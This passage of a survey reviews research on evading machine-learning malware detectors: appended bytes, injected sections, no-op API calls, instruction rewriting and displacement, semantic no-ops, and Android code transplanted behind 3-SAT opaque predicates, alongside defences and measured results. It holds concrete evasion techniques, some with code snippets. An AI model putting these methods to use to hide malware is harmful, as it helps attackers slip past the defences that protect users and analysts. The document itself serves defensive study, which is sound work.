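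Cutting works so well because it makes the padded and unpadded files identical, as the ideal cleaner would for every kind of change. But it can also remove bytes that a program uses, since installers often store their compressed contents after the last section and read them from there. Engine 2 caught 89.3% of the original malware but only 84.6% after the researchers cut the files, so it had apparently been using something in the part they removed.

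An attacker can avoid the cut by adding a section and listing it in the section table, so that Windows loads it with the rest of the program. Abusnaina and colleagues copied sections from harmless programs into malware until each file had ten. Detection by one commercial engine fell from 73.2% to 14.3%. Cutting the end, zeroing the gaps and stripping header and debugging information did not restore detection, which was then 13.5%. Removing that information also made the EMBER model much worse at recognising unaltered malware, because many of its features come from the header.

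As a more drastic step, Lucas and colleagues used a disassembler to find every section that contained no instructions, and replaced its contents with zeros before classification. This masks bytes in the gaps and at the end, and would also mask an added section if it held only data. Kreuk's attack then succeeded less than 15% of the time, except when it was used to hide malware from the third network. They measured this on a different, smaller collection of programs than the one that gave 98 to 100%, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for the change of programs to explain all of it.

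Masking does not harm the program, since it changes only the copy that the classifier reads. But it deletes the program's own constants, text and lists of library functions along with the added bytes. After masking, the networks still recognised 99% of malicious files but only 93% of harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 7 in 100. Antivirus companies often aim for 1 in 1,000. Masking would also have badly impaired Norton and ClamAV in the test with the Beagle.Y virus, because their signatures matched the virus's data, which masking deletes.

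Masking also removes nothing from sections that hold instructions. An attacker can put unreachable code there or rewrite the instructions, as Lucas and colleagues did in their own attack, which masking barely affected. A more precise tool would delete only the data that the program doesn't read, but opaque constants can hide which data it reads, so added bytes that never run can survive cleaning.

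### Classifiers that additions cannot mislead

A defender can also leave the added bytes in place and make sure they never help the attacker by using a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. Íñigo Incer and three colleagues proposed such classifiers for malware in 2018. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) described a simple way to train one by resetting every negative weight to zero after each training step.

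Suppose a classifier has two features, the number *a* of suspicious calls and the number *b* of strings typical of harmless software, and flags a program if its score is above 0. Ordinary training might produce the score 3*a* − *b* − 1. If the weights must be non-negative, *b* can no longer lower the score, so its weight ends up at 0 and training might produce 3*a* − 2 instead.

| Program | *a* | *b* | Ordinary score | Non-negative score |
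|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Virus with five strings appended | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Harmless address book | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1 |

The ordinary classifier detects the virus but misses the padded version. The non-negative classifier detects both, however many strings are added, but it also flags the address book. Raising its threshold enough to clear the address book would make it miss the virus even without padding.

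A better training method would not help here, because padding gives the virus exactly the same features as the address book. The defender needs a feature that distinguishes the two programs and the attacker cannot easily change.

Adding bytes must also never reduce the value of a feature. Appending bytes cannot lower a count of suspicious bytes, but it can lower their share of the file. If 40 of a file's 100 bytes are suspicious, appending 100 bytes that are not suspicious halves the share from 40% to 20%. A monotonic classifier that used this share would then give the file a lower score, even though the attacker had removed nothing.

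EMBER contains features of this kind, so Incer's method uses only the ones that cannot shrink. Abusnaina and colleagues tested it with the same limit of 1% false alarms. It caught 33.7% of the original malware, compared with 54.5% for the full EMBER model. After padding, it still caught 33.7%, while the full model caught 2.4%. Injecting sections reduced its detection rate to 17.8%, because this also overwrote existing bytes in the gaps, and the guarantee covers only additions.

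### Why non-negative weights failed in MalConv

Fleshman and colleagues also applied their method to MalConv and reported that it reduced evasion to almost 0%. However, Lucas and colleagues later found that networks with non-negative weights in the last layer were just as vulnerable to Kreuk's attack as undefended ones.

This is because an earlier layer can turn an increase in its input into a decrease in its output. For example, a small network might compute one intermediate value, *h* = max(0, 2 − *b*), where *b* is the number of harmless-looking strings in the program, and a final score of 3*h* − 1. The last layer's weight, 3, is positive. With no harmless-looking strings, *h* is 2 and the score is 5. After an attacker appends two, *h* is 0 and the score is −1, so the program passes as harmless.

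According to Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) in *MAL2GCN*, restricting every layer does not protect MalConv either. They trace the problem to the lookup table. Byte values are only labels, so the eight numbers the table gives for one value may be higher or lower than those for another. MalConv also fills the space after the end of a file with a special value. Appending bytes to the file replaces that value in the network's input, which can raise or lower the score.

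The restriction also reduced MalConv's accuracy from 94.98% to 90.50%, and the share of malware it detected from 93.14% to 84.37%. Kargarnovin and colleagues generated 2,000 variants of one malicious tool by adding harmless-looking code behind conditions that are never true. The restricted MalConv missed 99.92% of them. The researchers had switched off compiler optimisation when building the variants so that dead-code elimination would not delete the added code. A real attacker who compiles the program can do the same, and a defender who wants dead-code elimination has to run it on the finished file.

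Their own detector, Mal2GCN, uses a graph of which functions call which others, along with the library calls and strings in each function. Bytes added at the end of the file do not appear in this graph. Because the features are counts, non-negative weights in every layer make the detector monotonic. It caught all 2,000 variants, and the weight restriction lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The variants all came from the same tool, but the guarantee for added calls and strings does not depend on the test. It holds only if the attacker leaves the original calls and strings in place.

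### Certified detectors and attacks in 2025

A certified malware detector comes with a proof that no change from a stated set can make it label correctly detected malware as harmless. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a monotonic classifier has this property if none of the allowed changes can lower its features. They also prove that, conversely, any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a step that processes the features, followed by a monotonic function.

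They built monotonic detectors from 40 features that an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They tested each detector with eight automated attacks from a public toolkit on 200 malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. None of the files evaded the monotonic detectors.

The monotonic restriction made detection much worse, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. AUC fell from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network with the 40 features, and from 92.3% to 76.2% for boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees.

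The same attacks still worked on ordinary detectors in 2025. With EMBER features, 18% of the malicious files evaded the neural network, 19% evaded a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) and 25% evaded the boosted trees. Every file evaded a detector that classified programs by their nearest neighbours. These figures combine all eight attacks, so they do not show how many files would have evaded detection through padding alone. Making the boosted trees monotonic without changing the features did not help, and 26.5% of the files evaded them.

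Choosing features carefully gave much of the protection without the proof. An ordinary random forest with the 40 features had an AUC of 94.6%, and only 1.5% of the files evaded it. Gimenez and colleagues consider this the best compromise among the detectors they tested that had no special training against attacks.

Training a network on examples of altered malware is another way to learn suitable features. If attackers replace one library call with an equivalent, for instance, the count of the original call falls, but the combined count of the two stays the same, so the detector can use the total. A network trained on 1,033 such examples reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 4% of the files evaded it. The network protects only against the kinds of change in its examples, so the defender has to retrain it when attackers find a new one.

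## Instructions that run without changing what the program does

Some detectors run a program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and classify a record of what it does. The record usually lists the program's API calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Appended bytes and unreachable code don't appear in this record, so an attacker who wants to change it has to add calls that the program makes when it runs.

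Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, tested this kind of attack on a large scale. They ran 500,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, for two minutes each. They discarded files that tried to detect the sandbox or made very few calls, and used the remaining 400,000 or so to train and test 14 classifiers. Each classifier processes the record of calls in stretches of 140 and flags the program if any stretch looks malicious, so the attacker has to disguise every stretch.

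The attack only adds calls, but the wrong call can still break the program. An attack that Hu and Tan published in the same year could insert ExitProcess, which ends the program. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes that attack as infeasible in practice for this reason. Rosenberg's team used calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file.

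The attack works without a copy of the target classifier. The attackers sent the classifier queries, trained a substitute network to imitate its outputs, and used the substitute to choose which call to add at a random position. They repeated this until the real classifier changed its classification. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time against all ten neural networks and 99% of the time against a random forest. The success rate was about 70% against the other three classifiers, which worked less like the substitute. The added calls made up well under 1% of the record. Random changes fooled one of the networks about half the time, compared with 96% for calls chosen using the substitute.

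Rosenberg and colleagues compared the call records of 18,000 malicious programs before and after the change. Every original call still occurred, in the same order and with the same result. They also modified the ransomware WannaCry, which still encrypted files but was now classified as harmless. They tested only their own classifiers because they could not obtain a trial version of a commercial product of this kind.

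### Filtering the record

A defender could try to delete the useless calls from the record before classifying it, and failed calls are the easiest to spot. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018), a follow-up by Rosenberg's team, points out that almost any call can become a no-op with the right arguments, for example by opening a nonexistent file. Because a filter could ignore failed calls, the team chose calls that succeed, such as reading zero bytes from a real file or writing to a temporary file.

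A read of zero bytes is easier to filter than a write to a temporary file. A rule could recognise the read from the requested size alone. The write does change something, so the defender would have to show that the program never uses the file. The defender cannot show this from two minutes of recorded activity, because the program might read the file later.

A filter also has to examine the arguments of each call, and classifiers that do this are 4 to 10 times slower. The researchers described how to extend the attack to such classifiers by choosing the arguments along with the call, but reported no success rate for this version. They also suggested randomly varying the arguments to make filtering harder. They left testing defences to later work, so their results apply to unfiltered records.

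The researchers also tested a detector that combined the record with a list of text strings found in the file. Adding calls alone succeeded 46% of the time, down from 96% against a detector that used only the record. The most successful attack on the combined detector added both calls that run and strings that never run, and it succeeded 82% of the time.

Kucuk and Yan (2020), in *Deceiving Portable Executable Malware Classifiers into Targeted Misclassification with Practical Adversarial Samples*, attacked both kinds of detector with the same malicious program, Rbot. They tried to make each detector assign Rbot to each of 12 wrong categories (11 other malware families and "benign"). One detector counted how often each type of instruction appeared in the file. To mislead it, they copied blocks of Rbot's code and placed the copies behind conditions that prevented them from running. This worked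 for nine of the 12 categories, but made the files about 14 times as large on average.

The other detector counted the system calls Rbot made while running, so the copied blocks would have had no effect. The researchers instead added dummy API calls to the part of the program they expected to run, which worked for 11 categories and hardly changed the file's size. The percentages come from a single program and may not carry over to other malware, but the comparison shows that whether added code has to run depends on the classifier's input.

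### Rewriting and moving live code

Adding code that runs can also help an attacker evade a static classifier, because a defender cannot remove it just by finding code that never runs. Lucas and colleagues designed their 2021 attack on raw-byte networks with this in mind. They adapted two tools that protect programs from code-reuse attacks, in which an intruder assembles an attack from pieces of code already in a program. The tools rearrange the code to make those pieces harder to find and use.

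In-place rewriting replaces instructions with equivalents of the same length. Both of these instructions add 16 to the register `ebx`:

```
add ebx, 16      bytes: 83 C3 10
sub ebx, -16     bytes: 83 EB F0
```

The program does the same thing with either instruction, but two of the three bytes differ. The instructions can leave different values in the processor's status flags, so the tool makes the swap only if no later instruction depends on those flags. It can also exchange two registers throughout a stretch of code, reorder independent instructions, or change the order in which a function saves and restores registers. All of these techniques change live code without adding dead code.

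Displacement moves a stretch of code elsewhere in the file. The tool leaves a jump to the new location and adds another at the end of the moved code to return. The researchers filled the gap left behind with semantic no-ops, which the program executes when it returns. If a function was too short to provide enough code to move, they also added semantic no-ops after the moved code.

Plain no-op instructions did not mislead the networks, so the researchers wrote a set of rules that generates a wide range of semantic no-ops. A simple one saves a value, changes it and then restores it:

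```
save n
n = n + 26
restore n
```

The number 26 could be any other number without affecting the result, so the attacker can choose some of the bytes almost as freely as in a padding attack, even though the instructions run.

### Choosing changes with gradients

Random changes rarely got a file past the networks. The researchers generated 200 randomly altered versions of each of 100 files, and at most four of the files had any version that evaded detection.

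The padding attacks relied on the gradient, the direction in which to move the eight numbers that represent each byte to make a misclassification more likely. An attacker who changes instructions cannot simply follow the gradient, because most of the resulting bytes would break the program. The attack instead generates a random change that preserves the program's behaviour, works out how it would move the numbers, and checks whether that movement is roughly in the gradient's direction.

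Suppose for simplicity that each byte has only two numbers and that the gradient for one byte is (1, −2). Increasing the first number then helps the attacker, while increasing the second harms the attack twice as much. Two possible replacements for the byte compare as follows:

| Candidate | Change in the two numbers | Agreement with the gradient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1 | Keep |
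| B | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 | Reject |

The actual attack adds up the agreement over all the bytes of a function and keeps the change if the total is positive. The gradient is reliable only locally, and each accepted change can alter it, so the attack recalculates it before moving to the next function. It goes through the whole program up to 200 times and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the file.

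### How well the attack worked

Lucas and colleagues attacked the same three networks they used to test Kreuk's padding: MalConv, AvastNet and the pretrained Endgame. Their full collection contained 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. They tested the attack on 100 malicious files per network, choosing files that MalConv and AvastNet had detected with high confidence. They made ten attempts on each file and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked.

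In-place rewriting succeeded on at most 52% of the files, and it did best against Endgame. Displacement succeeded on at least 92% against every network, even when it increased the file's size by only 1%. Individual attempts were less reliable, and only half of those against Endgame succeeded with that 1% limit, although an attacker can try again. Displacement took about five minutes per attack, compared with 74 for rewriting.

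These attacks used gradients, which require a full copy of the network. An attacker who sees only the network's score can try each change and keep it if the score improves. With displacement, this simpler method worked on 95% of files against MalConv, 92% against AvastNet and 59% against Endgame.

The researchers then uploaded altered malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. A contract prevented them from using their main collection, so they used 95 malicious files from another source and retrained MalConv and AvastNet on a smaller collection. They had designed the changes to fool the three networks, not the commercial engines.

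| Version of the malware | Median number of engines that detected it, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Original | 55 |
| Compressed with the packer UPX | 59 |
| Random changes | 42 or 43 |
| Changes chosen with gradients | 33 to 36 |

Random changes, which any attacker could make, caused more than half of the drop, probably by breaking fragile signatures. The gradients accounted for the rest, so some of what misled the three networks also misled commercial products. One popular engine, whose maker advertises its use of machine learning, missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack.

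The researchers checked only some of the altered programs. They tested ten ordinary programs by hand, ran the built-in tests of another, and compared the behaviour of ten malicious programs in a sandbox. All the programs they checked still worked.

### Undoing rewrites and removing no-ops

Dead-code elimination cannot undo in-place rewriting, because the rewritten instructions are still necessary. Normalisation can undo it by converting equivalent instructions to a single version. Lucas and colleagues built a normaliser that searches for the version of a program whose bytes come first in dictionary order. In the earlier example, 83 C3 10 comes before 83 EB F0, so both instructions become `add ebx, 16`.

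In a separate test against Endgame, normalisation reduced the success rate of in-place rewriting from 62% to 3% without harming accuracy on the original files. It does not always produce the same standard form, because the search can get stuck when two kinds of rewriting interact, so that changing either alone makes the bytes worse but changing both makes them better. On two programs of moderate size, normalisation needed 2,000 rounds to reach the same result every time. Ten rounds were enough to defeat most attacks, but the defender would still have to disassemble every file before classifying it and know which rewrites the attacker uses.

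Defending against the semantic no-ops in displacement requires a different method. The 2005 normaliser deleted such code from viruses after proving that it had no effect. A similar tool could delete the three lines that save, change and restore `n`, even though they run every time.

Lucas and colleagues considered using that normaliser and then moving the displaced code back to its original position. They did not test this, because an attacker could respond by adding to the no-op an instruction that would change the program's data, and putting that instruction behind an opaque predicate. But the no-ops in the published attack did not contain opaque predicates. The success rates above were measured without a cleaner, so they don't show how many of those no-ops one would have removed.

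An attacker can also put code behind a condition that is almost never true, such as a random 32-bit number being exactly zero. The condition holds about once in 4.3 billion runs, and the attacker accepts that tiny chance of failure. Strictly speaking, the code is not dead, because it can run. A cautious cleaner has to keep it, even with a better prover, because deleting it would change what the program does on that rare run.

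Another defence is to replace a random quarter of the instruction bytes with zeros before classification. This can disrupt a carefully chosen sequence without the defender having to understand it. In the 2021 tests on the smaller collection, the success rate of an attack that combined rewriting and displacement fell from 83–100% to 0–20%, and overall accuracy dropped only slightly. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports much worse results. Displacement still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 86%. With false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000, the share of malware that the classifier detected fell from 96% to 56%, which is probably too large a drop for an antivirus product.

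### Training on altered programs

Adversarial training does not require proving which code is dead, because the no-ops can stay in the file. In 2021 it was too slow, because the attack took minutes or even an hour per file, so a single pass through the training data would have taken weeks.

For the 2023 study, Lucas and colleagues sped up the attack, trained on weaker versions of it, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. Training a network on an attack made it much more resistant to the same kind of attack:

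| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% |
| In-place rewriting | 26% | 6% |
| Kreuk's padding attack | 84% | 30% |

Training on randomly altered programs did not help, which fits the earlier finding that random changes rarely fool these networks. Training on one attack sometimes protected against another, and a network trained on three kinds of attack did nearly as well against each as the best specialised network. This is encouraging for defenders who do not know which of these attacks to expect.

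Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimated in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) that the best network from the previous study would still take about 174 days to train on a single processor. Most of that time goes into keeping the altered programs working. A static classifier never runs its training files, so they do not need to work. The team's faster method, GreedyBlock-training, therefore changes bytes to mislead the network as much as possible, even if this breaks the program.

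The new method used 91% less computation on average and produced networks that were more resistant to the attacks. It reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from as much as 100% to less than 20%, while the network still detected over 95% of unaltered malware with false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000. A defender can train against such programs without making any, although an attacker still has to produce one that works.

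### Models that compare machine code

Similar changes can mislead binary similarity models, which judge whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. Analysts use these models to find copies of known vulnerabilities or malware when they do not have the source code. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 9,565 altered versions of 620 ordinary programs and measured recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises.

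In-place rewriting reduced the recall of every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Recall before rewriting | Recall after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 94.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini | 88.6% | 55.4% |
| Asm2Vec | 81.9% | 73.3% |
| SAFE | 78.2% | 50.9% |
| Trex | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| BinShot | 95.3% | 27.1% |

BinShot relies on the relationships between instructions and does not use the control-flow graph. When the researchers changed only the order of a function's basic blocks in the file, BinShot's recall fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The other models performed much better, and several use the graph or approximate the paths execution could take.

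The researchers also added semantic no-ops to the start of each function, using a simplified version of the rules from the 2021 attack. This sharply reduced the recall of Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot. It hardly affected Genius and Gemini, because the extra instructions stayed inside the first block and left the shape of the graph unchanged.

When the researchers replaced the no-ops with junk that the program always jumps over, Asm2Vec was now barely affected. It samples possible paths through a function, and none of those paths includes the skipped instructions. The two graph models, Genius and Gemini, did worse than with the no-ops because the jump and the junk added a block to the graph.

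In another test, Uhm and colleagues tried to make BinShot treat unrelated functions as a match. They inserted instructions typical of one function at the start of another, choosing at each step the instruction that most increased the similarity score, and put a jump in front so that none of them would run. With a limit of 20 added instructions, the success rate ranged from 61% to 98%, depending on the function they were imitating. With a limit of 100, it was at least 98.9% for all ten functions, and successful attacks needed about 15 instructions on average. Reachability analysis could have found and deleted these instructions before BinShot compared the functions.

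## Benign code hidden behind false conditions in Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors with unreachable code that is harder to delete than the junk code that misled BinShot. They copied the code from real benign apps and put it behind opaque predicates. They also set out what any realistic attack on a program classifier has to achieve, and formally defined what it means to survive preprocessing.

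An Android app is a compressed file that contains bytecode (instructions for Android's virtual machine), resources such as images, and a manifest. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests and its main components, such as screens and background services. DREBIN takes features from both the manifest and the bytecode, so an attacker can add features through either.

### Adding lines to the manifest

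The simplest addition is a new line in the manifest. This one requests permission to make the phone vibrate:

```
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.VIBRATE"/>
```

An app can request this permission and never use it. Grosse and four colleagues built an attack from such lines in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016; conference version 2017). They used the DREBIN dataset of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, which describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their attack added only manifest features, because each one takes one extra line and does not interfere with what the app does. It changed at most 20 features per app, but the misclassification rate still reached 84%, according to *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (2019).

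*Android HIV* (2018) points out that lines added to the manifest cannot mislead a detector that ignores the manifest. Its attack also added library calls and strings to the bytecode, and it reduced DREBIN's detection rate from 97% to 1%.

Pierazzi and colleagues raised a different objection to the manifest attack, arguing that a defender could easily find and remove unused permissions and components that have no code in the app. A cleaning tool could, for example, work out which permissions the calls in the bytecode require and delete the rest. Ordinary apps sometimes request permissions they don't need, so the defender would have to clean the training apps in the same way.

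### Changing features and changing programs

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of all possible programs the problem space and the set of all possible feature lists the feature space. The feature mapping φ gives each program its feature list. A feature-space attack only changes numbers in that list, for instance from 0 to 1 for a component that the app lacks, while a problem-space attack has to produce a real app with the new features.

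An attacker can set each pixel of an image independently, so the actual change differs little from the intended one. Adding a call to an app can change more than intended, because the call needs valid arguments, and preparing them may require other calls and classes that the classifier also counts as features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the app's original feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the classifier scores x + δ + η.

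Suppose a linear classifier gives a malicious app a score of 2 and flags anything above 0. The attacker adds a map screen, which has a weight of −3 because maps are typical of benign apps. That feature alone would lower the score to −1. But the map's code also reads the phone's location, which has a weight of 1.5. The score becomes 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the classifier still flags the app. Other code might have side effects that lower the score further.

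Two theorems in the paper relate attacks on a program's features to attacks on the program itself. If no allowed change to the features would mislead the classifier, then no allowed change to the program will either, so an attacker can check the features first, which takes almost no time. But a successful change to the features guarantees a successful program only if the attacker knows how to produce any combination of feature values in a valid app. Android attackers usually don't, so they have to search for code whose features are close enough to the ones they want.

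In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained one set of Android classifiers on feature-space attacks and another on problem-space attacks. Retraining on feature-space attacks gave little or no protection against problem-space attacks, and the gap between the two sets of classifiers reached 96%. Retraining on one problem-space attack sometimes helped against others.

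### Four constraints on a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a problem-space attack should meet:

| Constraint | What it requires | How their own attack meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can really make the change, and the result is a valid app | It only adds bytecode and what that code needs |
| Preserved semantics | The app still does what it did before | The added code sits behind conditions that are always false |
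| Plausibility | The app looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic cleaning does not undo the attack | The conditions are hard for an analysis to resolve |

The case for plausibility is the weakest of these. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has asked analysts or users whether such apps look genuine, and that an opaque predicate is itself a form of obfuscation. They also question whether plausibility should be a requirement at all, since an app that only has to get past a classifier need not fool a person.

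### A definition of surviving preprocessing

The paper defines robustness to preprocessing with an equation. Let z be the original program, T(z) the program after the attacker's changes, and A a preprocessing step that the attacker expects the defender to use. The attack is robust if

A(T(z)) = T(z)

for every expected step A. In other words, cleaning must leave the attacked program exactly as it was.

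This is more than an attacker needs. The attack succeeds if the classifier still misjudges the program after cleaning, even if the cleaner has changed it. If h is the classifier's score and it flags programs above 0, the attacker needs only

h(φ(A(T(z)))) < 0.

The following toy program meets this weaker condition but not the definition. As in the earlier example, the classifier adds 2 for `read_contacts` and subtracts 0.8 for each display call:

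```
read_contacts();
if (0) {
    show_clock();
    show_date();
}
if (n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1) {
    show_logo();
    show_help();
    show_photo();
}
```

Before cleaning, the score is 2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2, and the program passes as benign. Dead-code elimination deletes the first block but keeps the second, because it cannot resolve the second block's condition. The score rises to 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the program still passes even though the cleaner removed two fifths of the attacker's code. By the definition, however, the attack is not robust.

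An attack that meets the definition survives the expected cleaning steps, because the classifier receives the same program and therefore gives the same verdict. An attack can also survive without meeting the definition.

Whether the equation holds also depends on code that the attacker did not write. If the original malware contains an unused variable, dead-code elimination will remove it and change the program. The equation then fails for every attack that leaves the variable in place, even if the attacker adds only live code or changes nothing.

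Another difficulty is that the definition depends on which preprocessing steps the attacker expects. An attacker who expects none meets it automatically, so calling an attack robust means little without a list of the steps it survives. Scano and colleagues call the requirement "poorly specified", mainly because unreachable code is hard to identify reliably, and they would not make it a strict condition. In the extended version of the paper, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), the abstract lists "absent artifacts" where the original lists robustness to preprocessing. This wording emphasizes traces the attacker leaves, so a variable forgotten by a programmer would presumably no longer count.

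### How earlier attacks compare

Pierazzi and colleagues used their framework to compare published attacks on several kinds of classifier. For attacks on files and programs, they judged robustness to preprocessing as follows:

| Attack | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Bytes appended to Windows programs | Removing redundant bytes would undo it |
| Changes to malicious PDF files | Vulnerable to the removal of misleading features, such as whether the file contains fonts |
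| Source code rewritten to imitate another programmer | Survives changes to tabs and spaces, because it does not rely on them |
| API calls that do nothing | Survives the removal of redundant code, but a filter could recognise the useless calls |
| Unused lines in an Android manifest | Easy to detect and remove |
| An earlier transplantation attack on Android | Its developers did not consider preprocessing |

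Pierazzi and colleagues reasoned about what a cleaner could do to the earlier attacks, but did not run one to measure how many examples would survive. Later tests agree with their assessment of the appended bytes, since cutting those bytes off restored most of the lost detection. Their verdict on API calls is less certain, because some useless calls, such as writes to a temporary file, are hard to filter.

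In 2017, Yang and three colleagues developed the earlier transplantation attack, which moved code into malicious apps but often broke them, on average after about ten changes. Ten changes would be too few to evade Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, since that usually requires changing more than 50 features. Pierazzi and colleagues wanted an attack that could add many features without breaking the app.

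### Transplanting parts of benign apps

The attack assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its training data and weights. DREBIN's weights are also easy to interpret. With each decision, DREBIN reports the most suspicious or most benign features it found and their weights, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes.

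The attackers began with the 500 features that most strongly indicated a benign app. For each feature they looked for five benign apps that had it, and cut out a slice of code from each. Take a benign app that opens a help screen:

```
page = make_page("help");
open(page);
```

To extract the help screen, the tool starts the slice at the second line and works backwards to collect the statements that prepare `page`. It then works forwards to collect the help screen's code and every function that code calls. The slice is a working piece of software, unlike a single call unrelated to the code around it.

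Next, the attackers put each slice into an almost empty app and extracted the app's features to estimate the slice's side effects before modifying any malware. They discarded slices whose features, taken together, looked malicious.

To disguise a malicious app, the attack ranks the remaining slices by how much each would lower that app's score. The map from the earlier example would lower it by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. If a help screen lowers it by another 0.7, the final score is −0.2 and the app passes as benign. DREBIN counts each feature only once, so a slice's effect depends on what the app already contains. If the malware already reads the phone's location, the map's use of location doesn't raise the score again, and the map lowers it by the full 3.

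Some additions change what the user sees even if the new code never runs. For instance, if an app declares in its manifest that it opens PDF files, Android will offer the app whenever the user opens one. Pierazzi and colleagues left out such declarations. They also allowed each slice to add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

Once the calculated score is low enough, the tool inserts all the chosen slices together, each behind a condition that should always be false. It then extracts the features of the finished app and confirms that the classifier labels it benign.

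### Why the conditions are hard to resolve

Dead-code elimination would remove transplanted slices guarded by a literal `if (0)`, so Pierazzi and colleagues followed Moser and colleagues in building their conditions from 3-SAT formulas. Each formula had about 40 variables and 184 clauses, and a clause is satisfied when at least one of its three alternatives is true. The program gives the variables arbitrary values and runs the slices only if those values satisfy every clause.

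As the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.3, random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one, and the formulas that are hardest to solve lie near this point. Pierazzi and colleagues used 4.6 clauses per variable to get formulas that were hard and very unlikely to have a solution. They discarded formulas of two special types that a program can solve quickly. They also varied the code of the conditions so that a defender could not search for one fixed pattern.

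Forty variables, a number taken from experiments published in 1996, are few for a modern solver. Trying every assignment would take 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, but better methods avoid most of this work. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, gives a proven bound that grows as 1.307ⁿ for n variables, which is about 45,000 at 40 variables, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Solvers are also often very efficient in practice, according to lecture notes from MIT, so an ordinary one should settle a single formula of this size in a fraction of a second. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 show that the worst-case cost grows more slowly than many experts had assumed, but they make no difference at 40 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version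 of one overtakes older methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

A cleaning tool has to extract the formula from the bytecode before it can use a solver. The formula is spread over loops and an array, so the tool has to unroll the loops and track every array element, which ordinary dead-code elimination does not do.

The simplified example in the paper's appendix creates another problem for the cleaner because the example chooses the variables in each clause at random while the app is running, so there is no single formula to solve. A solver that allows for every possible choice will find one that makes the condition true, for instance when all the variables are true, and will correctly report that the branch can run.

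In practice the branch almost never runs. The paper describes formulas in which each variable is negated with a probability of one half, so a given set of values satisfies a clause with a probability of 7/8. The chance of satisfying all 184 clauses is (7/8)¹⁸⁴, or about one in 47 billion. Pierazzi and colleagues tested 100 million conditions and reported that all were unsatisfiable and evaluated to false. Still, the chance is not zero, so the transplanted code, like the code behind a random 32-bit number in the previous section, is not strictly dead.

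Choosing the formula in advance does not entirely remove this small chance. Multiplying the same probability by the 2⁴⁰ possible assignments gives an average of about 23 solutions per random formula, so some formulas must be satisfiable. Many have no solutions, and a few have a great many. The 100 million tests probably used only one set of values per formula, which would almost never reveal a solution. A solver would prove the branch dead for some of these formulas and find values that reach it for others.

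### Results on DREBIN and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They trained the classifiers on a random two thirds of the apps and kept the rest for testing. Splitting the apps at random instead of by date made the test harder for the attacker, because the classifiers did not also have to handle newer kinds of malware.

The attack targeted both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Ordinary training can give a few features very large weights, so an attacker needs to change only those. Sec-SVM caps the size of each weight to spread the decision over more features. The cap lowers the detection rate even without an attack. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%).

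The researchers attacked only the malware that each classifier had detected. In one version of the attack, the app's score only had to fall below the threshold. In the other, the app had to look about as benign as many genuine apps do. FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool they used for transplantation, could not process every app:

| Classifier | Target score | Apps that FlowDroid failed to process | Evasion among the rest |
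|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 10.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Well below the threshold | 15% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 19.6% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well below the threshold | 26.7% | 100% |

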